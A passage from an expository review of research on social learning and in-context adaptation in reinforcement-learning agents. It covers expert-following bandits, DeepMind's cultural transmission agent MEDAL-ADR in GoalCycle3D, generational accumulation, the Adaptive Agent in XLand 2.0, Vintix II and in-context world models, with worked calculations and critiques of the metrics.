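where the sum runs over the arms a, π_own(a) is the learner's own probability that arm a is the best, π̂ᵢ(a) is how often player i has lately pulled it, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. It scores itself in the same way, then takes its lead from whoever has the highest Z.

Suppose there are three arms, c is 0.5, and the learner's own experience gives them probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%. A player that pulls the first arm 90% of the time, and each of the others 5%, scores 0.49. The learner itself scores 0.26, a player that picks at random scores 0.11, and one that pulls the third arm 90% of the time scores 0.04, so the learner follows the first player. But at the start, when the learner considers all three arms equally likely, the players that favor the first and third arms both score 0.27, and it can't tell which one is the expert until it has pulled some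 arms itself.

In simulations of a ten-armed bandit, this learner did better alongside a competent player than alone. When the only other player chose at random or always pulled the worst arm, the learner relied on its own experience and performed only slightly worse. An older method that assumes other players usually choose well did badly alongside those poor players, though it learned faster than this learner from a perfect one. Mirzaei and colleagues left tasks that change over time and transfer to new tasks for later work.

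A competent player may also have a different goal from the learner. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied how people handle this in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, with 298 participants across four experiments. A player has to reach a treasure chest that may be behind a coloured barrier, and only one of several wizards has the amulet that opens it. Other characters are after their own chests, but the player doesn't know which ones. The player loses 3 points for each step, 5 for asking a wizard, and 1 for each step they watch another character take. A wasted trip to a wizard four steps away therefore loses 17 points, so watching six steps is worthwhile if it has more than about a 35% chance of preventing that trip.

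Ying and colleagues built a model that infers the other character's probable goal and what its next moves would reveal, then weighs the drawbacks of watching against those of going ahead. The model's predictions of how long people watched scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Versions without the weighing step, without the inference about goals, or without either scored at most 0.21. People watched somewhat more than the full model predicted.

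In the fourth experiment, players knew which of two characters was the expert, who knew which wizard had the amulet, and which was the novice. On a map with few wizards, where the novice was about to ask one of them, players watched the novice. If the novice then headed for the barrier, that wizard had the amulet, and if it went to another wizard, there was one fewer to try. On a map with many wizards, ruling out one helped little, so players watched the expert instead. An agent that had learned to follow whoever looked most successful would have watched the expert on both maps.

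## Does the agent keep what it was shown after the expert leaves?

The social learners that did well in Maze had experts in the maze for the whole test. If the experts had left halfway through, an agent that only follows would have had no one to follow. Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind note that agents from this earlier work could not continue a demonstrated task within the same episode after the expert left, and they set out to train an agent that could.

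An agent can score well beside an expert because it copies each move as it happens, because it learned the order of the goals from the expert and remembers it, or because it worked out the order by itself.

### Following, remembering and managing alone

To separate these cases, the group runs the same trained agent, with its weights frozen, on the same unfamiliar task under three conditions. The expert is present throughout (the agent's score is then A_full), leaves halfway through (A_half) or never appears (A_solo). If E is the expert's own score, the cultural transmission metric is

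CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

Suppose the expert scores 20 in an episode.

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the order alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows but doesn't remember | 20 | 10 | 0 | ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1 |

An agent that scores nothing in all three conditions also gets 0, so the metric means little without the scores beside it.

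Values between these are harder to interpret. Take an agent that earns nothing alone, scores at a fraction f of the expert's rate while the expert is there, and at a fraction r of that rate afterwards. The formula then reduces to

CT = ¾ f + ¼ r

so memory accounts for only a quarter of the value. A perfect follower with no memory gets 0.75, and so does an agent that follows at 80% of the expert's rate and remembers at 60%. The group acknowledges this weakness in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, and measures recall separately.

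### GoalCycle3D

The metric is most useful on tasks that an agent can't easily solve alone but can solve after one demonstration. GoalCycle3D generates many such tasks. Each world is a square 16 to 37 metres across, with bumpy ground and obstacles to walk round or jump over. It contains coloured spheres, usually four to six, at random places. As in Goal Cycle, players have to visit the spheres in a hidden order. Visiting a wrong sphere subtracts 1 from the player's score, and the player continues as if that sphere had been its first.

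Because the reverse order also earns reward, a player that picks an order of n goals at random is right with probability 2/(n−1)!, which is 1/3 with four goals, 1/12 with five and 1/60 with six. Knowing part of the order helps much less than knowing all of it. In one four-goal game, a scripted player that circled three of the goals averaged 8.6 points, compared with 20.4 for one that circled all four, because the first player was penalized each time it closed the shorter loop.

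The agent senses the world through 196 simulated laser beams. Each beam returns the type and distance of the object it hits, plus the colour if the object is a sphere. Unlike the Goal Cycle agents, it also receives its last reward as an input, and its expert is a scripted bot that has access to the order from the start.

### Showing one of two equal answers

An agent might also behave differently when another player is present, without using anything that player does. For example, it might test spheres only when it is not alone. Its score would then rise with the expert present, and the metric would count the rise as transmission.

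Dawson and Foss introduced the standard check for this in animal behaviour research in 1965, using budgerigars. They set a task with two solutions, showed each half of the birds a different one, and recorded which solution each bird used. In GoalCycle3D, the two solutions are the goal order and its reverse. The researchers pick one at random for the expert to demonstrate, so an agent that needed only the expert's presence would go the expert's way about half the time. Over 1,000 trials, the trained agent went the expert's way in every correct lap it completed.

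This figure excludes laps that the agent got wrong, so it measures which way the agent went, not how often it succeeded. It is still strong evidence that the agent uses what it saw, which Run and Ding's check for learned adaptation requires.

What the agent remembers is less clear. The spheres stay in place when the expert leaves, so an agent that retraces a path and an agent that remembers a sequence of colours would make the same moves. If the spheres moved, an agent that remembered only the path would fail. Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that moving them when the expert disappears would separate the two possibilities, but they didn't run that test.

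### What the training needs

The group named its agent MEDAL-ADR after the ingredients of its training: memory, an expert, expert dropout, an attention loss and automatic domain randomisation. The memory is a 512-unit LSTM layer. The attention loss trains the network to locate the other player. The group tried the player's past, present and future positions as targets, and the present position worked best.

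Expert dropout hides the expert at intervals during an episode. At each step, the expert switches between visible and hidden with a small probability p. An episode lasts 1,800 steps and p starts at 20/1,800, so the expert switches about 20 times and each stretch lasts 90 steps on average. An agent that remembers the order of the goals keeps scoring while the expert is hidden, and ordinary reward is enough to reinforce this. Borsa and colleagues' agent also had to manage with its expert hidden, but its rooms never changed, so it could store them in its weights. The order in GoalCycle3D changes every episode, so the agent can only hold it in memory.

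Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI had used to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, widens the range of training tasks as the agent improves. Here it controls seven settings: the size of the world, two measures of bumpiness, the density of two kinds of obstacle, the expert's speed and the dropout probability p. Each setting has a range. Every ten minutes the system draws new settings, sometimes fixing one of them at an edge of its range, and measures transmission there. The upper edge then moves as follows:

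- outwards by one step, if the average CT is above 0.85
- inwards by one step, if it is below 0.75
- not at all, if it is in between

World size, for instance, starts at 20 metres and can grow a metre at a time to 32. OpenAI's version adjusted such settings based on the agent's score. That would work badly here, because each lap takes longer in a larger world, so even the expert scores less. The transmission metric accounts for this by dividing by the expert's score.

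To find out which ingredients matter, the group removed them one at a time and trained each version from ten random starting points. The top four versions in the table trained in small worlds with five goals and almost no obstacles, while the others trained in worlds with obstacles and rough ground.

| Version | Average result over ten runs |
|---|---|
| No expert | score of 0, learns to avoid the spheres |
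| No memory | score of 0 |
| No attention loss | score of 0, treats the expert as background |
| Expert always visible | scores more early on, but transmits less and can't manage without the expert |
| Hardest worlds from the start | hardly learns |
| Whole range of worlds from the start | about half the transmission of the full agent |
| All ingredients | highest score and highest transmission |

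The version that always saw its expert is close to the method Ndousse and colleagues used. It learned faster because it could follow the expert all the time, but its training didn't require it to remember anything.

Two of the zero scores are odd. The lone agents avoided the spheres altogether, although the first sphere always gives +1, so touching one and stopping would have scored higher. The agent without memory also scored zero, although it should have been able to follow the expert while it was in view. Because the expert was hidden for long stretches, following it may have brought too little reward for the agent to learn to do it. This is a guess, since the ablations don't include a memoryless agent with a permanently visible expert.

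The set of ingredients that Bhoopchand and colleagues call minimal is minimal only for this environment. They expect that a simpler environment or a stronger learning algorithm could make the attention loss unnecessary. They also list conditions their method assumes, including that an agent can find a first reward fairly easily, that mistakes are reversible, and that the order does not change during the episode.

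### Why the metric rises and then falls

Without domain randomisation, in a small flat world with four goals, training went through four phases.

At first the agent learned to move around, and its score barely improved. Then it learned to follow the bot, and the metric rose to 0.75. Next it learned to continue while the bot was hidden, and the metric approached 1. Finally it learned to test the spheres itself and use the results, and the metric fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising.

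The metric falls because it subtracts A_solo twice. Once the agent can find the order alone, A_solo catches up with A_full and A_half, and the difference disappears. The agent even outscored the expert bot, because the bot always walks to the centre of a sphere, though touching the edge is enough to score. The agent scored highest at the end of training, but by then its transmission metric was no better than that of an agent that had never noticed the expert.

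Harder tasks prevent the fall. In another run, the system enlarged the worlds whenever the metric passed 0.8, and the metric then stayed above 0.7 until training ended. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the agent stops relying on the expert unless the expert keeps knowing something the agent can't easily find out. The curriculum that produced MEDAL-ADR therefore deliberately kept the agent from learning to do without the expert, because the researchers wanted to study transmission. MEDAL-ADR is very good at using a demonstration, but that does not make it good at exploring, and it fails in the paper's only example of it playing without any expert.

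### Tests in unfamiliar worlds

Training MEDAL-ADR took more than 300 hours, at roughly four million steps an hour. The group then tested the agent on worlds and goal orders held out of training. The expert in these tests was a recording of a team member who knew the order and had played the same task alone. The agent had trained only with bots, which move differently from people. It had also never played a four-goal game, since the best agents trained with five goals.

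In empty worlds, the transmission metric reached 0.85 with four goals and was lower with five. By the formula above, an agent could get 0.85 by following the expert perfectly and then scoring from memory at 40% of the expert's rate, or by doing both at 85%. The ability is called zero-shot in the preprint and few-shot in the journal version, although the agent's weights stay fixed in both.

The agent can't have succeeded by memorising the layouts. Even a coarse grid allows 53,130 placements of five goals, and choosing five colours out of eight multiplies this by 56, to about three million layouts. Training in flat, empty worlds of the largest size used at most 50 of them, and the tests used 12, so the chance that any test layout had appeared in training is about one in 5,000. A familiar layout could also come with a different goal order.

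To test recall directly, the group let the agent play for ten consecutive stretches of 900 steps, with the expert present only in the first. The version trained with an expert that was always visible stopped scoring almost as soon as the expert left. MEDAL-ADR continued to do well for several stretches, whether the bot or the human had given the demonstration, although no training episode had lasted longer than two stretches.

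Remembering for that long may be easier than it sounds, because the task is a loop. An agent that completes each lap correctly sees the whole order again, so it only has to remember the order from one lap to the next. A task with a single long sequence of steps, such as a recipe, would not give it that reminder.

In a wider range of worlds, the expert left after 900 steps, and the group divided the agent's score over 1,800 steps by the expert's score over the first 900. A perfect follower would score 1 if it remembered nothing and 2 if it remembered everything. The agent scored well above 1 in most worlds, including many with settings up to 20% outside the training range. It remembered every type of path with five goals, and did well with four goals and with the simplest six-goal games.

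Recall failed in several places:

- In larger worlds, scores fell gradually as the size increased.
- Where the terrain and the obstacles were both well beyond the training range, the score dropped below 1. The agent could still follow, but it remembered nothing useful.
- With six goals and a path that crosses itself, the agent followed perfectly but remembered poorly.
- When the expert moved at random part of the time, the agent could recall the order at up to 30% noise. At 50% it could only follow.

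In a larger world a lap takes longer, so the agent has to remember the order for more steps before seeing it again. Training also limits how far back the network can learn to remember, because it computes weight updates over 800-step sequences. The group suggests more training, longer sequences and a larger memory as remedies.

The results with human demonstrations are weaker evidence than they look, because all the demonstrations came from one person, who knew the game, the goal and probably what the agent would need to see. Bhoopchand and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about people in general.

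### Single units in the memory

The group also recorded the 512 values in the agent's memory at every step of 200 episodes and trained a small classifier to predict from them whether the expert was present. In agents trained with the attention loss, fewer than 20 units accounted for more than 90% of the classifier's weight, and their values changed sharply when the expert disappeared. The group calls these units social neurons. In agents trained without the attention loss, the classifier did badly and no unit stood out. The value of another unit, the goal neuron, rises when the agent enters a sphere and stays high until the agent leaves, whether or not the sphere gives a reward.

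These findings explain why the attention loss helps, because agents trained without it had hardly any record of the expert in their memory. The findings are less informative about recall, because neither kind of unit holds the order of the goals, which the agent has to remember. To check the social neurons, the group replaced their values with random numbers in the classifier's input, not in the agent while it was playing, so the check doesn't show that the agent relies on them. The classifiers that Yamin and colleagues trained in ForkWorld came closer to testing recall, because they recovered the hidden fact itself. A similar test here would try to read the next correct sphere from the agent's memory after the expert had left.

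### Passing it on

An agent that remembers a demonstration can then demonstrate to another agent. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether successive agents can build up knowledge this way, each learning from the one before and adding to it. They call this in-context accumulation. All the agents have the same frozen weights and start with a blank memory, so each generation can learn from the last only by observing its behaviour.

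Goal Cycle doesn't suit this experiment, because an agent that knows the order has nothing more to find out. Cook and colleagues used tasks with more to learn:

- Memory Sequence is a hidden string of up to 24 digits, each of which can take three values. The agent names them one by one, gets +1 for a correct digit and −1 for a wrong one, and a wrong one ends the trial. There are four trials.
- Goal Sequence takes place on a seven-by-seven grid with three types of goal, which the agent has to visit in a long order that doesn't repeat.
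- The third task is a version of the travelling salesperson problem, in which the agent has to find a short route through six cities without seeing where all of them are.

Training follows RL², with an expert added. Cook and colleagues corrupt the expert's knowledge of the answer so that it makes mistakes. At each step of trial k, counting from zero, the agent sees the expert with probability 1 − k/(K−1), where K is the number of trials. With four trials, the expert is always visible in the first, two thirds of the time in the second, one third in the third and never in the last. The agent therefore learns to learn from others early and to act alone by the end, when it will have to serve as an example.

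At test time there is no expert, so the first generation works alone. When its trials are over, the researchers save an agent's memory from the start of its last trial and restore it to that agent at the start of every trial the next generation plays. The new agents see their predecessor repeat its final trial each time, while they gather experience of their own.

The test for success compares G generations that get T steps each with a single agent that gets all G · T steps:

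R_T(last generation) > R_{G·T}(one agent)

where R is the return on tasks that training didn't include. The lines of agents passed this test on all three tasks, averaged over ten runs. On Memory Sequence they also outperformed the error-prone experts they had trained with. On Goal Sequence their scores usually dipped a little in the last trial or two, when the predecessor was mostly or entirely out of view, so they still leaned on it somewhat.

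An ideal single agent would never do worse than a line of agents with the same total number of trials, so this result needs careful interpretation. In Memory Sequence, finding a digit by guessing takes one wrong guess on average, and each wrong guess ends a trial. Four trials therefore reveal between three and four digits to an agent that forgets nothing. A second agent that sees those digits can use its own four trials to find the next few, but a single agent with eight trials could do the same without learning from another agent. If the line does better, the single agent must be failing to use its extra trials.

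Cook and colleagues used two kinds of single agent as baselines. One trained on episodes as long as a single generation's, so in the test it had to continue for much longer than it had in training. The other trained on episodes as long as all the generations combined, which is hard to do, and it made no meaningful progress on the travelling salesperson problem. Splitting a long period of learning across generations gives each agent an episode short enough to handle. This is a practical advantage over RL² as it was in 2024, and a better method for training over long episodes could remove it.

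The line of agents also had more experience than the formula counts, because each generation had several members and each member played its own copy of the task. In Memory Sequence there were three members per generation, so the line used three times as many steps in total as the single agent.

Selection also helps later generations. In Goal Sequence, each generation sees only the agent from the previous one that earned the highest reward in its final trial. If three agents are equally skilled and their scores vary randomly in a bell curve, the best of the three will score about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on average, so each generation learns from an agent chosen partly for luck as well as skill. In Memory Sequence, new agents see the whole previous generation, listed in order of performance, so they only have to learn which position to trust. This ranking does the same job as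 the colours in Goal Cycle, and Cook and colleagues compare it to the signs of prestige that people and animals use.

Unexpectedly, agents that trained with very accurate experts on Memory Sequence accumulated less over the generations, probably because they had come to rely on copying and hadn't learned to explore. Agents that trained with very unreliable experts also did badly, because they had learned little from watching. On Goal Sequence, the best experts to train with were more accurate than on Memory Sequence, but still imperfect. Finding and following another agent is harder there, so a clearer example helps more.

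A generation can also pass on its knowledge in words. In *Language and Experience* (2025), each agent played a game for two lives and then wrote advice for its successor, over ten generations and ten games. Scores rose in every game that the agents hadn't mastered from the start, with occasional setbacks in two of them. One cause of the setbacks was that a message could describe only one of several good strategies, which steered later agents away from the others.

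Written accounts lose information too. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models in worlds where the researchers knew exactly what an agent should pass on. All six lost information at each handover, and a chain of eight agents made only as much progress as a single agent made in about four lives.

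## How well do agents trained in simulation transfer from their own trials?

The first generation of agents in Cook and colleagues' experiments had nobody to watch at test time, so it had to learn from its own trials, as most agents in a new environment must. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) addresses this problem at a far larger scale than the small grids and bandits of early meta-RL.

### XLand 2.0 and its hidden rules

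The agent acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that it sees through a small first-person image. The world has terrain to climb and objects such as cubes, spheres and pyramids, in black, purple or yellow. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward for as long as the goal is met, so a quicker solution earns more.

Often the goal object doesn't exist at the start, and the agent has to make it by triggering production rules. When a rule's condition is met, the objects in the condition vanish and the rule's listed products appear. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come within a metre of each other.

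The agent always receives a description of the goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden. The hidden part can be a whole rule, one object wherever it occurs in the rules, or only the relation that triggers a rule. In the last case, the agent might know, for example, that a sphere and a cube matter, but not whether they have to touch.

The task generator starts from a goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger in order. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead ends, rules that use up objects without producing anything useful. A dead end can make the goal unreachable for the rest of the trial, so trying everything at once is a poor strategy. The next trial restores the starting state, except for the direction the agent faces, and what the agent has learned about the rules still applies.

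Four of the hand-written test tasks look identical at the start because they have the same world, the same goal and the same number of hidden rules. In one, the player has to bring together two objects of matching colour. In another it has to trigger three rules in sequence, in a third two of the three rules are dead ends, and in the fourth it has to destroy a black sphere before making the goal object. No fixed policy can do well on all four, so the agent has to infer the hidden rules.

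### The training

XLand 2.0 can express at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks. Before training, the team sampled 25 billion of them by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, each made up of a goal and its rules. The agent then trained as in RL², on episodes of one to six trials, and the reward from every trial counted.

Its memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its internal values for the most recent steps and reuses them at later steps. Each of its six layers stores these values for 300 steps. Because the values in one layer already summarise earlier steps, information from up to 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps back can in principle reach the agent. Trials last 75 to 300 steps, so this covers six of the longest trials.

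Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything, so an automatic curriculum selects the training tasks. The main version trains only on an archive of 1,000 tasks. It continually tries out new tasks, scores each by how badly the agent predicts its own future reward in the last trial, and replaces the lowest-scoring task in the archive if the new one scores higher. It uses the last trial because bad predictions there suggest that the agent hasn't mastered the task, while in early trials an agent is bound to predict badly because it is still exploring.

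For the first four billion steps, the agent also learned to match the choices of a smaller teacher network trained beforehand. The single-player agent has 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps. Training the teacher and the agent took about five weeks in total on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

### The first trial and the later ones

The team froze the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with new worlds and games that don't appear in the training pool. Each task's score is the agent's reward in the last trial, divided by the best last-trial reward of a copy of the agent that the team had trained further on the test tasks. A score of 1 is therefore roughly the best this kind of agent can do.

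When it gets a single trial, the agent scores as well as a baseline trained only on single-trial episodes, so learning to use several trials didn't lower its score on the first. The baseline can also test a rule and use the result within that trial, so this comparison doesn't show whether a fixed policy would have done as well. The team didn't report results for an agent without memory.

With more trials, scores rise over more than 80% of the test set. The largest gain comes between one trial and two, and scores keep improving up to thirteen, although training never went beyond six. (The team compared the sorted scores at each number of trials, which shows that most of the distribution moved up but doesn't count the individual tasks that improved.)

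A task called 3 Spheres Jumbled shows how remembering earlier trials helps in later ones. Holding one of three spheres produces the goal object, and a player has time to reach only one sphere per trial. Nothing indicates which sphere is right, so every player has a one-in-three chance on the first trial. A player that remembers its failures succeeds with probability 2/3 on the second trial and always on the third, while a fixed policy does no better on the third trial than on the first.

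The score counts only the last trial, so it leaves out any reward the agent lost while exploring. The agent also doesn't explore more when it has more trials. It receives the number of trials left as an input, yet its first-trial score is the same whether it has one trial or eight. Wang and colleagues' bandit agent, by comparison, gave up reward on its first pull to find out which arm was good. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* suggests that giving up early reward may not be worthwhile in XLand, or that training may have discouraged it by counting the reward from every trial and giving later rewards less weight.

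A second version of the agent trained on one-player tasks and on two-player tasks with a shared goal. Its scores rose with more trials on almost 90% of the two-player test tasks. On the 216 of these that one player could solve alone, two copies of the agent did much better than one copy paired with a partner that acted at random, which suggests that the copies divided the work.

The agent can't have memorised these test tasks, but they all come from the training distribution. The 30 hand-written one-player tasks differ a little more from the training tasks. They use the same objects and kinds of rule, but the designers chose situations that people find natural, and a few of these are rare in training. In Push, Don't Lift, for instance, hidden rules destroy any object the player picks up, whereas the vast majority of training tasks require lifting.

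### The comparison with people

A hundred people played the 30 hand-written tasks after practising on 23 others. Because people remember earlier episodes, each player played each task in a single episode of one, two, three, five or eight trials. That gave about 19 attempts for each combination of task and number of trials.

The median score rose with the number of trials for both the people and the agent, and the agent improved at least as fast, especially over the first few trials. Their absolute scores are harder to compare. The people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, but they also saw a sharper picture and had unlimited time to read the visible rules before each trial. The team therefore also rescaled each group's scores by that group's best score.

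The agent needs about as many trials as a person does, which is what "human-timescale" means here. This comparison leaves out the agent's training before the test, which took 100 billion steps, or more than a century of play at the agent's speed.

The agent and the people failed at different tasks. Only the agent solved Small Workstation, All Rules Visible, where the player has to combine eight small objects on a high plateau without knocking any off. People could solve Spacer Tool, but the agent couldn't. In that task two objects have to come together, but touching or lifting either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. Using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand, and extra trials didn't make up for that.

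### A demonstration in the first trial

The team also tested whether the agent could use a demonstration, although it had never trained with one. During the first trial, a teacher controlled the agent's body while the agent's memory recorded what happened, and then the agent took over. The agent saw the demonstration in first person, whereas in Goal Cycle's social learning the learner sees the expert from outside.

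The median score after a demonstration was higher than without one at every number of trials, but lower than the teacher's. The agent copied well when the route was short or the solution used one or two rules. When the solution used three or more, it usually remembered only some of them and went back to experimenting. It didn't remember long routes either, probably because the demonstration didn't fit into memory. A 40-second trial fills all 300 steps of memory, so the agent begins to lose direct access to the start of the demonstration as soon as the next trial starts.

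A demonstration can also correct a habit. Two tasks have the same layout, but in one the agent has to fetch a black cube on the left, and in the other a yellow cube on the right. On its own, the agent tended to go for the black cube in both tasks, but after one demonstration of the yellow task it went to the right.

The team repeated the test with human demonstrators on six tasks. The agent did better than the human demonstrator on two, both short navigation tasks. It still failed at Spacer Tool and at a similar task in which the player has to transform an object to carry it. Each demonstration contained the whole solution, but the agent hadn't learned in training to represent or carry out that kind of solution.

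### Which ingredients mattered

| What the team varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Type of memory, at equal network size | a plain recurrent network didn't adapt; adding attention over stored steps recovered most of the gain; Transformer-XL did best |
| Choice of training tasks | both automatic curricula clearly beat random choice; the archive did best, above all with many trials |
| Transformer size, 6 to 265 million weights | larger was better, mostly in later trials |
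| Reach of the memory, 600 to 4,200 steps | longer was better, mostly in later trials |
| Task pool, 200 million or 25 billion | the larger pool was better, with more benefit for the larger network |
| Teacher at the start | without one, the largest network did worse than a network a tenth its size; with one, it did better |
| Trials per training episode, up to 6 or up to 24 | with 6, improvement stopped after 13 trials; with 24 and a longer memory, it continued in episodes of over 30 minutes |

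The recurrent network failed in XLand, whereas a recurrent memory was enough in GoalCycle3D, but the two tasks make different demands on memory. Every completed lap in GoalCycle3D repeats the goal order, while an agent in XLand may have to recall one event from several trials ago.

Larger networks also need more computation. When the team gave every network the same amount, performance peaked at a middle size, with 57 million weights in the transformer. Larger networks still did better if the comparison counts only the computation for learning, not for acting. Most of the comparisons rest on a single training run each. The median score had a standard deviation of at most 0.04 across five runs of one version, so relying on single runs is less of a worry here than it was in Goal Cycle.

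I suspect that the larger task pool helped because it had more distinct worlds and games, and that the number of combinations hardly mattered. Each run in that comparison lasted 25 billion steps. The curriculum runs 30 episodes of each task it accepts, which is roughly 20,000 steps per task if a trial averages about 190 steps. One run therefore has time for about 1.25 million tasks, less than 1% of the smaller pool. That pool combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, so an agent would see each world about 300 times and each game about 25 times. With the larger pool, it would see each world about 25 times and each game about 2.5 times.

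The complexity of the worlds also matters. In a single empty room with thousands of different starting positions, performance began to fall once networks exceeded 42 million weights, while in varied worlds it kept improving with size. The two sets of agents had different teachers, though, which may explain some of the difference.

### Vintix II: with an expert's record and without one

Other researchers train agents on recordings, so the agents don't have to collect their own experience. In *VINTIX II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) scaled up the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action from a record of a task. Their model has 928 million weights and trained on 710 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, simulated bodies, driving and heating buildings. They held out 46 more tasks for testing.

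The recordings come from an expert for each task, with varying amounts of noise added to its actions so that the data also contains poor play. Every situation is labelled with the action the expert would have chosen. The model receives up to 4,096 of these steps in shuffled order and has to infer the task from them. It produces an action by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps. This lets it represent two quite different good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, instead of averaging them and hitting the obstacle.

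The frozen model was tested on the held-out tasks in two ways. In one, its context held 2,500 steps of expert play on the new task. In the other, its context started empty and filled up with the model's own attempts. A score of 0% matches random actions, and 100% matches the expert.

| Domain | What is new in the held-out tasks | With expert context | From an empty context |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | road maps | 102% | similar |
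| ControlGym (control systems) | particular systems | 100% | similar |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | mixed weather, after training on hot and cool | 92% | similar |
| CityLearn (energy use in homes) | the last two months of the year | 78% | similar |
| Industrial-Benchmark (plant control) | a setting of 80 to 100, after training on 0 to 75 | similar | 100% on all five tasks |
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies) | gravity and the thickness of the air | similar | 80% to 100% |
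| Kinetix (2D physics puzzles) | new puzzles | similar | 30% or less on four of six |
| HumEnv (humanoid movement) | new poses and movements | similar | 0% to 20% |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | new manipulation tasks | higher | 0% to 60% |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | new manipulation tasks | higher | −130% to 30% |

The model did about equally well with both kinds of context in eight of the ten domains, but in two of these, Kinetix and HumEnv, it mostly did poorly even with expert context.

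The good scores come mainly from domains in which a familiar task changes slightly, which may leave little to infer. Polubarov and colleagues, for example, varied gravity by 10%. In MetaDrive, all the expert play came from three fixed drivers, two networks trained on randomly generated roads and one hand-written program, and each succeeded on at least 95% of its maps. An agent can therefore drive on an unseen map without inferring any hidden fact, so a score of 102% is little evidence of adaptation. Scores from the first and later attempts on each held-out task would show whether the model improved with repeated attempts.

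New goals in a familiar task are a better test. In the Meta-World tasks the model had trained on, Polubarov and colleagues moved the goal to positions absent from the recordings and kept it fixed across attempts. Starting with an empty context, the model reached 85% of the expert's score. REGENT, an earlier agent that looks up similar moments in demonstrations, scored three points less with 100 expert episodes to draw on. The model only had to find out where the goal was, which it had practised in training.

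On the five new Meta-World tasks, the model starting from an empty context scored about 0% at closing a box and at picking an object from a bin, 10% and 20% on two others, and 60% at locking a door. It did much better with expert context, beating its 2025 predecessor by 63 points and REGENT by about 8.

I think the gap comes from how the model was trained. It learned to predict the expert's action from a record that somebody else had produced, and was never rewarded for producing an informative record itself. The Adaptive Agent, by contrast, was trained on the total reward of whole episodes, so it benefited from exploring early. When the context is empty, the model falls back on behaviour from the tasks it knows. If none of them resembles closing a box, its attempts may all fail in similar ways, and it may learn little from them about what would work. An expert's record removes the need to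 search. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that models of this kind are good at exploiting what they have and weak at exploring. They also cite earlier arguments that nobody should expect adaptation to new Meta-World tasks without extra information.

Agents trained on recordings can sometimes still explore usefully. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) describes a model, also trained purely offline, that guided its own exploration on small, unseen decision problems. It solved them in far fewer episodes than Q-learning or UCB-VI, an algorithm that seeks out uncertain actions. The problems' small size may explain why the model could explore them.

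Vintix II can't attempt tasks with a new format of observations and actions, because it has separate input and output layers for each format it was trained on. One held-out task for two robot hands had a format not seen in training, so Polubarov and colleagues gave it a score of 0.

### Predicting what actions do under unfamiliar rules

An agent can also use experience to predict what its actions will do. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies this ability on its own in world models, networks that predict the next observation from the current one and an action. The paper's model also receives up to 256 transitions from the new environment as context, each a picture, an action and the next picture. The transitions come from random actions, so the tests measure how well the model uses evidence but not its evidence gathering.

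The main test environment is a 17-by-17 grid with five commands (up, down, left, right and wait). Hidden rules change what the commands do. One rule turns every command by 90 degrees, another adds a wind that pushes the agent south, and a third makes the agent bounce off walls. The models trained on nine single rules and were then tested on ten pairs of rules that they had not been trained on together, such as turned commands with wind. They predicted the agent's next position correctly 31.6% of the time without context and 69.3% of the time with 256 transitions as context.

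In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed the context, a check similar to the one Run and Ding propose for learned adaptation. Yan and colleagues also used the models to plan routes to a goal.

| Context | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same map | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Right rules, different map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
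| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Right rules, actions shifted to the wrong transitions | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| One transition repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Context from a different map was just as useful as context from the same map, so the models use it to infer the rules, not the map. Context generated under the wrong rules led to worse results than no context.

These pairs are new combinations of parts that the models had seen in training. Yan and colleagues also tested single rules that the models had never seen. They withheld thirteen grid rules, one at a time, and trained the models on a larger set of related rules. With 256 transitions, accuracy on the withheld rules averaged about 91%, ranging from 67% for moves of three squares to 100% for ordinary moves. Accuracy was much lower in PointMass, where the agent pushes a mass around. Yan and colleagues trained the models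 there with forces of two and three times the normal strength, in both directions, and tested them at four times. The models had to pick the true next image out of 64, so guessing would give 1.6%. Context raised their accuracy from 11.7% to 32.9%.

Average accuracy can rise even when models fail almost completely on the cases where a new rule applies. One of the thirteen withheld rules was a gate that blocks sideways moves in every even row. Training had included gates on odd rows and on columns. With 256 transitions, accuracy on this rule rose from 66.8% to 87.3%, but it fell from 52.6% to 0.4% on the 507 questions per model in which the gate should have stopped the agent. These make up about 12% of all the questions, so they account for nearly all the remaining errors. The models had apparently inferred from the context that movement was normal, and they predicted that the agent would walk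 straight through the gate.

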